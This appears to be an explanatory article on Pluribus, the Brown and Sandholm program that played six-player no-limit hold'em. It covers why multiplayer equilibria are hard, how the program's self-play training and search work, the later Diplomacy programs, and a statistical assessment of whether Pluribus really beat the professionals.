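# Pluribus and the forecasts about AI at six-player poker

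## Why was six-player poker thought harder for AI than two-player poker?

Pluribus is a poker-playing computer program made by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI. Their July 2019 paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reported that it was stronger than top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Sandholm recalled in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he had never imagined this would happen "in my lifetime", but Brown had predicted early in 2017 that it could happen within two years. Because researchers predicted the timing in advance, Pluribus is a test of how well experts can foresee progress in their field.

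### The game and its hidden cards

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are then dealt face up. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the version that Pluribus played. Every player starts each hand with 10,000 chips. Before play begins, Player 1 must bet 50 chips and Player 2 must bet 100. The larger of these forced bets is the big blind, which is also the unit for measuring winnings. Players then bet in four rounds, first with only their private cards, then after three shared cards appear, after the fourth and after the fifth. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise. "No-limit" means that a player can raise by as much as all their remaining chips. If two or more players are still in at the end, the player with the best five-card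 hand wins the pot. The two-player game (heads-up) and the six-player game (six-max) share these rules, apart from small differences in who acts first.

In an invented hand, Player 3 folds, Player 4 raises to 300 with two kings, and everyone else folds except Player 2, who calls with the eight and seven of hearts. The pot is now 650. The first three shared cards are the ace of hearts, the nine of hearts and the four of clubs, so one more heart would give Player 2 a flush. Player 4 bets 400 and Player 2 calls. The fourth card, the two of spades, helps neither player, and neither bets. The fifth card is the jack of clubs, which leaves Player 2 without a flush or even a pair. Player 2 still bets 1,000 into a pot of 1,450.

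Player 4 cannot see that this is a bluff. The kings beat a bluff but lose to anyone holding an ace. Calling costs 1,000 chips and wins 2,450 if Player 2 has nothing, so calling is profitable if more than 29 percent of Player 2's bets here are bluffs (1,000 divided by 3,450). Player 4 should always fold if Player 2 bluffs less often than that, and always call if Player 2 bluffs more often. To avoid being exploited, Player 2 has to bluff at exactly the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for Player 4.

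A good chess move is good however often a player chooses it, as Facebook (2019) pointed out when it announced Pluribus, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other cards. A chess program can also solve an endgame without knowing which opening led there, whereas a poker program can judge the last bet only by considering all the hands the player would have played the same way up to that point.

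All of that is also true of two-player poker, and programs had learned to handle it there by 2017. They used an idea from game theory that works far better for two players than for six.

### What an equilibrium does for two players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players can randomise. A game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses add up to zero.

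Rock-Paper-Scissors is the standard small example. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In equilibrium, both players pick each option a third of the time. Against an equilibrium player, Rock wins, loses and ties equally often, for an average score of zero. Paper, Scissors and any mixture of the three also average zero, so no strategy can beat the equilibrium player on average.

The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that at equilibrium the first player wins an amount v on average. By definition, the second player cannot gain by switching strategy. Since the first player can lose chips only to the second, no such switch can push the first player's average winnings below v. If the two swap seats regularly, as poker players do, any advantage of position cancels out and the equilibrium player at worst breaks even on average.

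In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player using the equilibrium strategy neither wins nor loses on average, even against someone who always plays Rock. In poker, opponents make mistakes that lose them chips against an equilibrium strategy, so a program can beat strong humans without studying them. Brown and Sandholm note that the programs that reached superhuman level in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

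### What goes wrong with more players

The argument fails at one step when there is a third player. The second player can change strategy, gain nothing or even lose by it, and still make the first player lose chips, because the third player can now win them.

In games with more than two players, even if everyone correctly computes an equilibrium and plays their part in it, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. At equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but the whole pattern can rotate, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Suppose the ring is a clock face and there are three players. Alice computes the equilibrium 12–4–8 and takes its first position, 12 o'clock. Bob computes 1–5–9 and takes the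 second, 5 o'clock. Candy computes 3–7–11 and takes the third, 11 o'clock. Alice and Candy are then one hour apart instead of four, and Alice would do better at 2 o'clock. If only whole hours count, there are four evenly spaced patterns, and three players who choose among them at random will agree one time in sixteen. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because each player can pick any equilibrium and the resulting pair of strategies is also an equilibrium.

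Other players can also do active harm. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a tournament in which programs played the game with slightly different payoffs. There are twelve spots, and each of the three stands earns the sum of the distances to its neighbours on either side, so the total is always 24. Even spacing is an equilibrium here too. The table shows what happens to Candy, who stays at 8 o'clock throughout.

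| Positions | Alice | Bob | Candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 12, Bob 4, Candy 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Alice moves to 9 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Bob then moves to 7 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Alice's move does not lower her own score, but it shifts three points from Candy to Bob. Bob's move then completes what Zinkevich and colleagues call a "sandwich". In the actual tournaments, two players much more often formed a milder alliance by placing their stands on opposite sides of the ring, which limits the third player to 6 points wherever it goes. In the 2010 tournament, two of the three programs stood opposite each other in 96.7 percent of rounds, compared with about 23 percent for random play.

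The same thing happens in poker. Researchers often study it in three-player Kuhn poker, a toy version with a four-card deck, one private card each and a single permitted bet of one chip. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, derived a family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other while still playing an equilibrium strategy. Waugh (2014), in *2015 three-player Kuhn competition*, called the game "unsolvable" because two coordinated programs can take advantage of an equilibrium player. The rules of real poker forbid collusion, but even without it, one opponent's blunder can make the equilibrium player lose chips to another opponent.

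An equilibrium strategy can still win in practice without its guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs from a university class project. It came first, with a score of 2.81 against 2.54 for the runner-up. The result is weak evidence about professionals at a full table, because student programs are an easy test and the game is tiny.

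The other difficulty is finding an equilibrium. Efficient methods exist for two-player zero-sum games. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, the problem is PPAD-complete. A solution always exists, but nobody has an efficient general method for finding it, and most researchers doubt that there is one. Even approximating an equilibrium is hard in theory, outside special cases. Three-player zero-sum games are no easier, because adding a dummy player can turn a two-player game into a zero-sum one. Suppose a couple would like to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. If they meet, the one who prefers that event gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If they miss each other, they get nothing. Adding a third player who makes no decisions and loses 5 points whenever the couple meet makes the game zero-sum without changing the couple's problem.

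Exact methods have been limited to games close to toy size. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that the best complete algorithm for more than two players can handle only a handful of possible strategies per player. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) still uses three-player Kuhn poker as its main test, and solves it in under 2.5 seconds. Size adds to the theoretical difficulty, because every extra player multiplies the situations a program must consider when it looks ahead during a hand. Facebook judged that the earlier techniques could not have scaled to six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

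Some press accounts were unclear or wrong about why six-player poker is harder. The game is still zero-sum, as long as the house takes no fee. If Player 4 folds the kings in the invented hand, Player 2 gains 750 chips, Player 4 loses 700 and Player 1 loses the forced 50. Scientific American nonetheless contrasted six-player poker with earlier benchmark games by saying that those were zero-sum. Kahn (2019), in *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, wrote that in games with more than two sides an equilibrium "often doesn't exist" or is too hard to calculate. The claim about calculation is right, but the claim about existence is wrong. Adding players changes how one player's gain relates to another's loss.

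Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as a goal for six-player poker and aimed for a program that would consistently beat elite humans, whatever the theoretical properties of its strategy.

### Poker programs before 2019

AI had only recently beaten top players at two-player no-limit poker. In April and May 2015 Claudico, a program by Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, played 80,000 two-player hands against four leading specialists and lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried (2015) reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the loss was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level.

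Ganzfried also describes a mistake Claudico made because it rounded bets. The two-player game has about 10¹⁶⁵ positions, so Claudico worked from a simplified version with only a few bet sizes and rounded an opponent's bet to one of them. In one hand it rounded a large raise down, acted as if it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of close to 10,000, and folded a hand it should have played.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built next, beat four professionals over 120,000 two-player hands in January 2017. The Gradient's *Libratus* gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with 99.98 percent statistical significance. (Researchers usually write this as 147 mbb/game, or thousandths of a big blind per hand.) This decisive win came 20 months after the clear loss. Brown told The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that nobody, including the makers, had expected such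 a wide margin, and that betting sites had made Libratus a 4:1 underdog.

AI programs had a thinner record in poker with more than two players. AAAI, the main American association for AI research, added a multiplayer event to its computer poker competition in 2008. The strongest three-player programs used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that shifts towards actions that would have done better in past iterations. CFR provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it has no such guarantee in other games. *Using counterfactual regret minimization to create a competitive multiplayer poker agent*, a University of Alberta thesis, nevertheless describes CFR programs that were the strongest in the 2009 competition at three-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. Ganzfried and colleagues were cautious about such results because few programs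 had entered, their skill was uncertain, and the winners might have "happened to outperform mediocre opponents". There had been no comparable match against top professionals to settle the question.

Burch (2015), in *ACPC*, relayed a consensus, shared by the organisers, that the three-player event "seems stagnant", and a proposal to replace it with six-player no-limit. A member posting as sganzfri (2015), in *Proposal for 6-player no-limit Texas Hold'em event at 2016 ACPC*, argued that strong six-player play would need "significant algorithmic innovations", since even the existing three-player methods would be hard to adapt. Brown replied that the Carnegie Mellon team would enter, and a team from Prague was almost sure to.

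The six-player event did not make the 2016 programme. Waugh's *Call for Participlation* (2015) offered two-player no-limit and three-player Kuhn poker, with the older limit events in doubt. In February 2017 Brown still expected a six-player league. In an interview quoted in Card Player's *Updated Poker Machine To Take On Poker Players*, he said six-player poker was "a little bit beyond" Libratus for now, but research would begin once the league existed. The competition then ran short of money. In November, Waugh (2017) apologised in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* because the results were months late. They included nothing on six players, and the discussion group of the Annual Computer Poker Competition shows no announcement of six-player results up to the end of 2018. Forecasters in those years could see how fast two-player programs were improving, but they had no six-player scores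 from the competition.

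## How does Pluribus play, and how far does its method reach beyond poker?

Before Pluribus plays any opponents, it plays against copies of itself to compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint strategy. During a hand, it searches for a better strategy for its current situation. It uses no records of human games and does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

### Simplifying the game

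Six-player no-limit hold'em has far too many situations for a program to consider each one separately, so Brown and Sandholm had Pluribus treat similar ones as the same, a technique called abstraction.

One kind of abstraction limits the bet sizes. The rules allow a raise of almost any whole number of chips, but it makes little difference whether a player bets 200 or 201. At each decision, Pluribus considers between one and 14 raise sizes. In the last two betting rounds, the blueprint allows at most three sizes for the first raise: half the pot, the whole pot or all remaining chips. Even this reduced game has about 665 million possible betting sequences.

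The other kind groups cards. Before any shared cards appear, there are only 169 strategically different starting hands, and Pluribus treats each one separately. By the last betting round there are about 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards. The blueprint sorts them into 200 groups and plays every combination in a group the same way. A ten-high straight, for example, may share a group with a nine-high straight. This can erase small differences that matter against top players, so when Pluribus searches during play, it treats each hand separately in the current betting round and groups cards only for later rounds.

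### Learning from regret

Pluribus computes its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, a form of CFR that samples possible hands instead of going through all of them. It starts by playing at random. In each iteration it simulates a hand, goes back over one player's decisions and works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It controls all six players, so it can simulate how the others would have responded. It subtracts the current strategy's average value from each action's value and adds the result to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, counting negative regrets as zero.

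Suppose that folding is worth 0 chips from this point on, calling is worth 70 and raising is worth 50. A program that picks each a third of the time earns 40 on average, so the regrets are −40, 30 and 10. Counting the negative regret as zero leaves 0, 30 and 10, so the program next calls with probability 3/4 and raises with probability 1/4, which earns 65 on average. If the three values stay the same, the next update adds −65, 5 and −15. The totals are then −105, 35 and −5, so the program always calls. In real training the values keep shifting because the other players' strategies are changing too.

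CFR's guarantee is weaker with six players. In the long run, it does as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. In self-play those opponents are copies of the program, so the guarantee does not cover play against other opponents.

Ordinary CFR starts from random play, and the influence of that start fades slowly. After T iterations, the first still has a 1/T share of the total weight. Pluribus uses Linear CFR, which gives the first iteration a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on. The weights add up to T(T + 1)/2, so the first iteration's share is 2/(T(T + 1)). After 100 iterations that is 1/5,050, or about 0.02 percent, compared with 1 percent in ordinary CFR.

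Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give an extreme example with three actions whose payoffs are 0, 1 and −1,000,000. After one round of random choice, the first two have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, because both are far better than the third. Older versions of CFR need 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, while Linear CFR needs 970.

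Pluribus used linear weighting only for the first 400 minutes of training, after which the benefit no longer justified the extra arithmetic. Brown and Sandholm suspect that linear weighting made learning about three times faster. They think a shortcut that usually skips actions with very negative regrets doubled the speed again. Both figures are estimates because measuring each improvement against humans would have cost too much.

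### Looking ahead when cards are hidden

Pluribus usually plays the first betting round straight from the blueprint. From the second round on, it always searches.

A chess program looks some moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches. Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show that this fails when information is hidden, because a position's value can depend on how often a player makes the move that leads to it. Suppose Alice chooses first and hides her choice from Bob, who then chooses. If Alice looks one move ahead and assumes that Bob will play the equilibrium strategy, every choice has a value of zero, so she may as well always play Rock. But Bob can then switch to always playing Paper, which lowers the value of Rock to −1.

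The solution is to let players choose, at the point where the search stops, which strategy to follow for the rest of the game. Suppose Bob can choose there between always playing Rock, always playing Paper and always playing Scissors. He can't see what Alice picked, so his choice can't depend on it. If Alice plays Rock more often than Scissors, Bob gains by always playing Paper, and he has a similar answer to any other imbalance. Alice's search therefore leads her back to playing each option a third of the time.

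In Pluribus, each player still in the hand chooses among four such continuation strategies, which are the blueprint and three versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus makes each biased version by multiplying the probability of that action by five, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 20 percent, the version biased towards folding folds about 56 percent of the time, calls 33 percent and raises 11 percent.

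Four options can be enough because players choose separately in each situation they can tell apart, which allows many combined strategies. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) note in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that ten options in each of 100 situations make 10¹⁰⁰ combined strategies. They tested the idea in two-player poker with Modicum, a program that ran on a four-core processor. Its opponents were Baby Tartanian8, which won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2016, and Slumbot, which won in 2018. The table gives Modicum's results in mbb/game, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

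| How Modicum played | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one fixed continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with a choice of continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Offering a choice of continuations clearly helped against Baby Tartanian8. Against Slumbot, the difference from ordinary lookahead is within the margin of error.

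In Modicum only the opponent could choose a continuation, which made the program too cautious. Pluribus corrects this by letting the searching player choose as well. It also cuts its search short less often than press accounts suggest. In the first betting round, the search stops at the end of the round. In the second, if more than two players began the round, it stops at the next shared card or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases it runs to the end of the hand. A full search early in a hand with several players would be impractical. Brown and Sandholm call stopping early the most important improvement, and estimate that it cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

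### Planning for every possible hand

If Pluribus were in Player 2's seat for the last bet of the invented hand, it would first work out a strategy for every hand it could hold at that point. Bluffs should make up about 29 percent of its 1,000-chip bets, so if it would bet with ten possible strong hands, it should also bet with about four weak ones. It would then follow that strategy for the hand it actually holds.

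Pluribus also estimates which cards its opponents hold. At the start of a hand, it gives each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards the same probability. It then updates these probabilities as if its opponents played the way it would. If Pluribus would always raise with two kings but only half the time with an eight and a seven, a raise doubles the odds of kings relative to eight-seven.

Human opponents do not play exactly like Pluribus, so these estimates can be wrong. Brown and Sandholm call the approach "unsafe search", and it has no performance guarantee even in two-player games. They used it because it tends to perform better in practice than the safer methods and is about four times faster. To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round instead of from the latest decision, to allow for opponents having played that round differently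 than it would have.

If an opponent bets an amount that the search did not include, Pluribus adds that amount and searches again. This avoids the kind of rounding error that made Claudico lose a hand in 2015, although Pluribus still rounds some bets in the first round.

### What it cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and less than 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm put the price at about $144 at the cloud-computing rates of the time. That price covers only the final run, not the years of research behind it. Libratus had needed about 1,200 times as many core hours, or around 15 million according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

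During play, Pluribus ran on two CPUs with less than 128 GB of memory. Libratus had used 100 CPUs, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had used 1,920 CPUs and 280 graphics processors. When playing copies of itself, Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand, roughly twice as fast as professionals usually play. The advance came from better algorithms, so trends in computing power would have been a poor guide to its timing.

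### How its play differs from that of humans

Because Pluribus learned without human examples, its habits are independent evidence about good play. They support the usual advice against "limping", which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in training and gradually dropped it, except in the seat that has already paid half a big blind and can call for less.

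Pluribus makes "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next. In the invented hand, Player 2 would have made one by calling 400 and then betting as soon as the two of spades appeared.

A commenter on *Let's Read*, an online guide to the paper, explains why donk bets have a bad reputation. An opponent who has just shown strength will often bet again, so a player with a good hand usually wins more by waiting. Betting first makes sense when the new card is much more likely to have helped the caller, because the opponent may become cautious and stop betting. The commenter suggests that professionals may avoid donk bets because balancing them is complicated and gains little, but had found no published hands that would settle the question.

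Professionals also noticed the program's bet sizes and its randomness. Darren Elias, one of its opponents, said humans try to mix their actions at random too, but "most people just can't" do it consistently.

### Is the method specific to poker?

Brown and Sandholm conclude in their paper only that self-play combined with search can produce superhuman strategies in some large games with many players and hidden information, even without strong theoretical guarantees. One such game is enough to prove this. Brown went much further in an interview with Fortune (2019), saying the technology could apply to "countless scenarios", including business negotiations and cybersecurity. Blair and Saffidine (2019), in *AI surpasses humans at six-player poker*, a commentary published alongside the paper, wrote only that such research may lead to more widely applicable algorithms.

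Sandholm had already founded two companies with exclusive licences to his laboratory's technology. Strategic Machine works on poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot on defence and intelligence. The companies show that Sandholm saw uses outside poker, but not that the method works there. Brown and Sandholm published only an outline of the code to avoid harming commercial poker, so other researchers could not simply run Pluribus on new problems.

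Facebook AI (2019) described the techniques as "not specific to poker" and said they need not require expert knowledge. That is fair for CFR and the general idea of the search. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) reports that depth-limited search worked in experiments on a range of other games with hidden information. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) builds on the choice of continuation strategies.

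Other parts of Pluribus depend on poker. Brown and Sandholm chose the raise sizes by hand, based on what earlier versions had used, and grouped the cards by poker-specific features. Three of the four continuation strategies are defined by folding, calling and raising. Poker also suits the method. There are only 1,326 possible private hands, so a program can plan for all of them, and since good players fold most hands immediately, a search usually has to consider only a small fraction of them.

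Two critics in Mind Matters' *Can the AI Poker Champ Improve Real-World Decisions?* doubted that the method would be useful outside games. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, argued that the number of possible paths grows so fast that programs will always misjudge long-term strategy. But abstraction and depth-limited search are designed to handle that growth, and they worked well enough for Pluribus to beat professionals.

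Brendan Dixon, a software developer, objected that searching "to the end of the game" cannot help a self-driving car, because most real decisions have no such end. Dixon was relying on a description of Libratus, and Pluribus can stop its search earlier. But part of the objection still holds, because Pluribus judges a position where the search stops by simulating the rest of the hand and counting the chips, which requires known rules, a definite end and a score.

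Many real decisions have no agreed way to score the outcome. The writer Maria Konnikova, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), made this point about Libratus, using the example of a kidney exchange that Sandholm helped to design. The exchange's designers had to decide how far to favour speed and the number of transplants over fairness, and a search algorithm cannot make that choice for them.

Researchers and commenters also disagreed about how much Pluribus had shown about games with many players. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher quoted in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit*, called the step from two players to six "actually a big deal". Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that it had not been clear beforehand whether the two-player techniques would be enough to reach the top level. Another commenter on *Let's Read* saw no new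 insight into multiplayer games, reasoning that poker players hardly cooperate, so a near-equilibrium strategy should win anyway. Both views can be right, because Pluribus was a technical advance in a game that avoids one of the main difficulties of having many players. Facebook AI itself warned that poker offers little chance to communicate or collude, and that self-play fails in some very simple coordination games.

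### From poker to Diplomacy

After Pluribus, Brown told Scientific American that the team would "close the books on poker" and extend the work to other games. Brown and colleagues at Facebook turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their moves at the same time, and whoever controls 18 centres wins outright. Winning almost always takes help from other players, whose armies can support an attack. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to cooperate through their moves.

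*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that combines a blueprint with a regret-based search, as Pluribus does. But SearchBot learned its blueprint from 46,148 games between humans. It also searched only one turn ahead and assumed that everyone would follow the blueprint afterwards, without the choice of continuations that Pluribus allows. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent (one seventh) for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

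Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then tried self-play without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Their program DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, averaging 78 percent after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six copies of SearchBot scored 11 percent, which is below average. A single SearchBot among six copies of DORA did far worse, at 1.1 percent. Two versions of DORA trained separately also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5 percent among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 percent when the roles were reversed.

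This is probably because each training run arrived at its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack. A program that follows one set of conventions does well among copies of itself but badly among players who follow another. The Lemonade Stand Game has the same problem. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast this with six-player poker, where self-play alone was enough. SearchBot is only a stand-in for human players, so the experiment is indirect evidence of how DORA would do against people.

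Adding human data back solved much of the problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus to maximise its score minus a penalty for departing from a model of human play. The larger the penalty, the more closely the program imitates people instead of playing purely to win. During training, it models the other players as more human-like than itself. Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. The programs came first and third in the ratings, and both had a higher average score than any human who played more than two games.

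## Did Pluribus beat the professionals, and how sure is the result?

Pluribus very probably had an edge over the professionals it faced, but its size is uncertain. Pluribus lost chips in the main match, and the claim that it won depends on a statistical correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments, the first with one copy of Pluribus among five humans and the second with one human among five copies.

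### The two experiments

Thirteen professionals, each with at least $1 million in poker winnings, took turns in the first experiment. They included Greg Merson, who won the 2012 World Series of Poker main event, and Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at six-player no-limit cash games. Over 12 days, groups of five played 10,000 hands online with Pluribus, usually at four tables at once. They had no time limit on decisions but could not use software to help them.

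The players knew which opponent was Pluribus but knew each other only by aliases such as MrWhite and MrOrange. The aliases stayed the same throughout, so players could learn each other's habits. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to collude, try to identify each other, or mention the experiment to anyone while it was running.

The chips were play money, but the professionals shared $50,000. Each player was paid a base rate of $1 per hand, which rose by half a cent for every mbb/game they won and fell by half a cent for every mbb/game they lost, after a correction for luck. The rate could not go below $0.40 or above $1.60. At four tables they played about 180 hands an hour, so they earned between $72 and $288 an hour.

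In the second experiment, Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series main event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better got another $2,000. Loeliger also played 5,000 hands in this format, but too late for the *Science* paper. Facebook AI published his result in its announcement.

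The table gives Pluribus's margin over the humans in mbb/game, after the correction for luck. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good for Pluribus if it had no edge. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the margin. Loeliger's p-value and the last row follow from the published margins and standard errors, assuming the three players' luck was independent.

| Test | Hands | Margin | Standard error | 95% interval | One-tailed p |
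|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | −1 to 97 | 0.028 |
| Elias against five copies | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | −3 to 83 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson against five copies | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | −14 to 65 | 0.107 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 3 to 62 | 0.014 |
| Loeliger against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | −15 to 25 | 0.31 |
| All three together | 15,000 | 23 | 10 | 3 to 44 | 0.013 |

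A margin of 48 mbb/game is 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, or $480 per 100 hands if the big blind is $100. Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that elite professionals aspire to beat weaker players by roughly this much. The edge is large if the estimate is right, but the interval for the five-human match runs from slightly below zero to twice the estimate.

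The humans in that match played 13 more hands than planned. Brown and Sandholm excluded the extra hands, but including them would have raised the margin from 47.7 to 50.9, so they were worth about 33 big blinds to Pluribus, even after the correction for luck. Facebook AI gave the p-value as 0.021 instead of 0.028. The higher margin would produce a p-value of 0.021 with the same standard error.

### How AIVAT removes luck

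The correction is called AIVAT. Suppose Pluribus is Player 2 in the invented hand, and the fourth shared card is about to be dealt. It will be a heart about one time in five. Suppose Pluribus's position is worth an estimated 1,500 chips if a heart comes and 200 if it does not, for an average of 460 before the deal. AIVAT subtracts 1,040 chips from Pluribus's result if the heart comes and adds 260 if it does not.

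These corrections cancel out in the long run, because a correction of 1,040 one time in five balances an opposite correction of 260 four times in five. They would still cancel out if the estimates of 1,500 and 200 were wrong. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they do not favour either side.

AIVAT corrects for Pluribus's own random choices in the same way. If Pluribus bluffs 30 percent of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs when an opponent is weak is partly luck. AIVAT also estimates what Pluribus would have won with each other hand it could have held, since opponents who cannot see its cards would have acted the same. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows how often they would have acted differently.

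For the games with one human, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. If the human and the copy both folded in the first betting round after identical play, the hand counted as zero.

The Pluribus paper reports that AIVAT, a method of correcting results for luck, cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes 10,000 hands roughly as informative as 90,000 uncorrected ones. *AIVAT* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, found a similar gain in two-player no-limit poker. The standard deviation fell by about 68 percent, so a match would need about a tenth as many hands.

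### Pluribus lost chips

TechSpot reported that Pluribus won "a virtual $48,000" against the five professionals. That figure is the corrected margin of about $4.80 per hand multiplied by 10,000 hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) states that Pluribus finished the match with a negative payoff.

The size of the loss can be estimated from a table in the 2019 supplement, which lists each human's win rate after removing only the luck of the private cards. Weighted by the number of hands each played, these rates imply that the humans won about 725 big blinds. Pluribus therefore lost about 73 mbb/game, or about $72,500 in total at a $100 big blind.

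The uncorrected score is too noisy to show which side was better. If AIVAT cuts the variance ninefold, the standard error without it is three times as large, or about 75 mbb/game. A program with a true edge of 48 mbb/game would then finish at −73 or worse about one time in 20.

The result therefore depends on whether Brown and Sandholm applied AIVAT properly. Kim and Sandholm show that AIVAT can give false results if researchers choose the value estimates after seeing the data. By tuning the estimates to the released Pluribus hands, they could make any player appear to have won, and the same player appear to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. In another run, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

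They conclude that researchers must fix the estimates in advance, and add that the 2019 results "were correct". Sandholm is an author of both papers, so that statement is not an independent check. Pluribus's blueprint existed before the match and would be a natural source of fixed estimates, and Brown and Sandholm used it for their table of individual results.

Outsiders can confirm from the released hands that Pluribus lost chips, but they cannot recompute the 48 mbb/game. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) includes all 10,000 hands, with everyone's cards, bets and winnings. In an example from *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, Pluribus folds a five and a three, and a player called MrBlue wins a pot of 3,900 chips with two tens. But the data do not include how likely Pluribus was to choose each action, so Kim and Sandholm could use only a weaker form of AIVAT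 that corrects for the cards.

*Rational AI* (2021) used the hands to compare how humans and Pluribus respond to triggers of irrational play. It warns that some of the data may be mislabelled, and counts 13 human aliases across 67 sessions. Mixed-up aliases would distort the results of individual humans but not Pluribus's total.

### Were there enough hands?

The matches with Claudico and Libratus were eight and twelve times as long as Pluribus's, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes even Claudico's result as "on the very edge of the statistical test". AIVAT compensates for most of the difference in length, but Pluribus's margin was also smaller and so harder to detect. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that a two-player program beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands, about ten times Pluribus's margin.

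Brown and Sandholm also used a one-tailed test, which can show only that Pluribus was better, not that it was worse. This halves the p-value. A two-tailed test of the five-human match gives 0.056, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is reasonable for a claim of superiority, but a result that is significant only under that test is not strong evidence on its own.

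The better argument is that Pluribus came out ahead in two separate experiments. Adding their z-scores (each margin divided by its standard error) and dividing by the square root of two gives a combined z-score with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. Pluribus therefore likely had an edge in at least one of the two formats.

Pluribus could have won 48 mbb/game without being better than the best human at the table, because in six-player poker one player's mistakes can benefit several opponents. The most active participant won 142 mbb/game over 9,121 hands, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm rightly say that such figures don't support conclusions about individual players. Loeliger's near-tie also leaves open whether Pluribus was the better player, because the data are consistent with a small edge for either one or no edge.

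### Can one program among several players be measured fairly?

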